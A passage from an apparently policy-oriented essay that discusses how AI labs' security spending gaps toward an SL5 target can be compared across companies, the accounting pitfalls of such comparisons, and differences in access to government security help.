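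A lower bound on cost also doesn't show that a lab should spend the money. Under the extreme formula, a lab might need to spend the full $2 billion to reach SL5 and gain nothing from it until the government acts. The worked example is more encouraging, because money alone reduces the risk more than state inputs alone do. Even there, closing three quarters of the lab's spending gap would not remove three quarters of the risk.

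The dollar figure is most useful for comparing companies. If no lab has access to the intelligence agencies' files, they all share that disadvantage, so differences in their spending gaps reflect things they control. A board, insurer or regulator can ask why one lab is $3 billion short and another only $1 billion, and understand the answer without a security clearance. Few alternative measures allow this, because most depend on secret results or on judgements that vary between assessors.

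Comparing labs' security spending is fair only if they count the same things. One lab may include its guards under property costs, while another pays for them through the rent on a data centre. A lab that overpays for equipment will also seem closer to its target than one that bargained well. An analyst could avoid both problems by listing the measures each lab still lacks and using the same prices for every lab.

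Labs with the same spending gap may still differ in their access to things money can't buy. A company with a large defence contract may have 50 cleared engineers and regular briefings, while a competitor has only a former FBI agent on staff and a phone number to call. Anyone who publishes the dollar figure should therefore list beside it the kinds of government help each lab gets.
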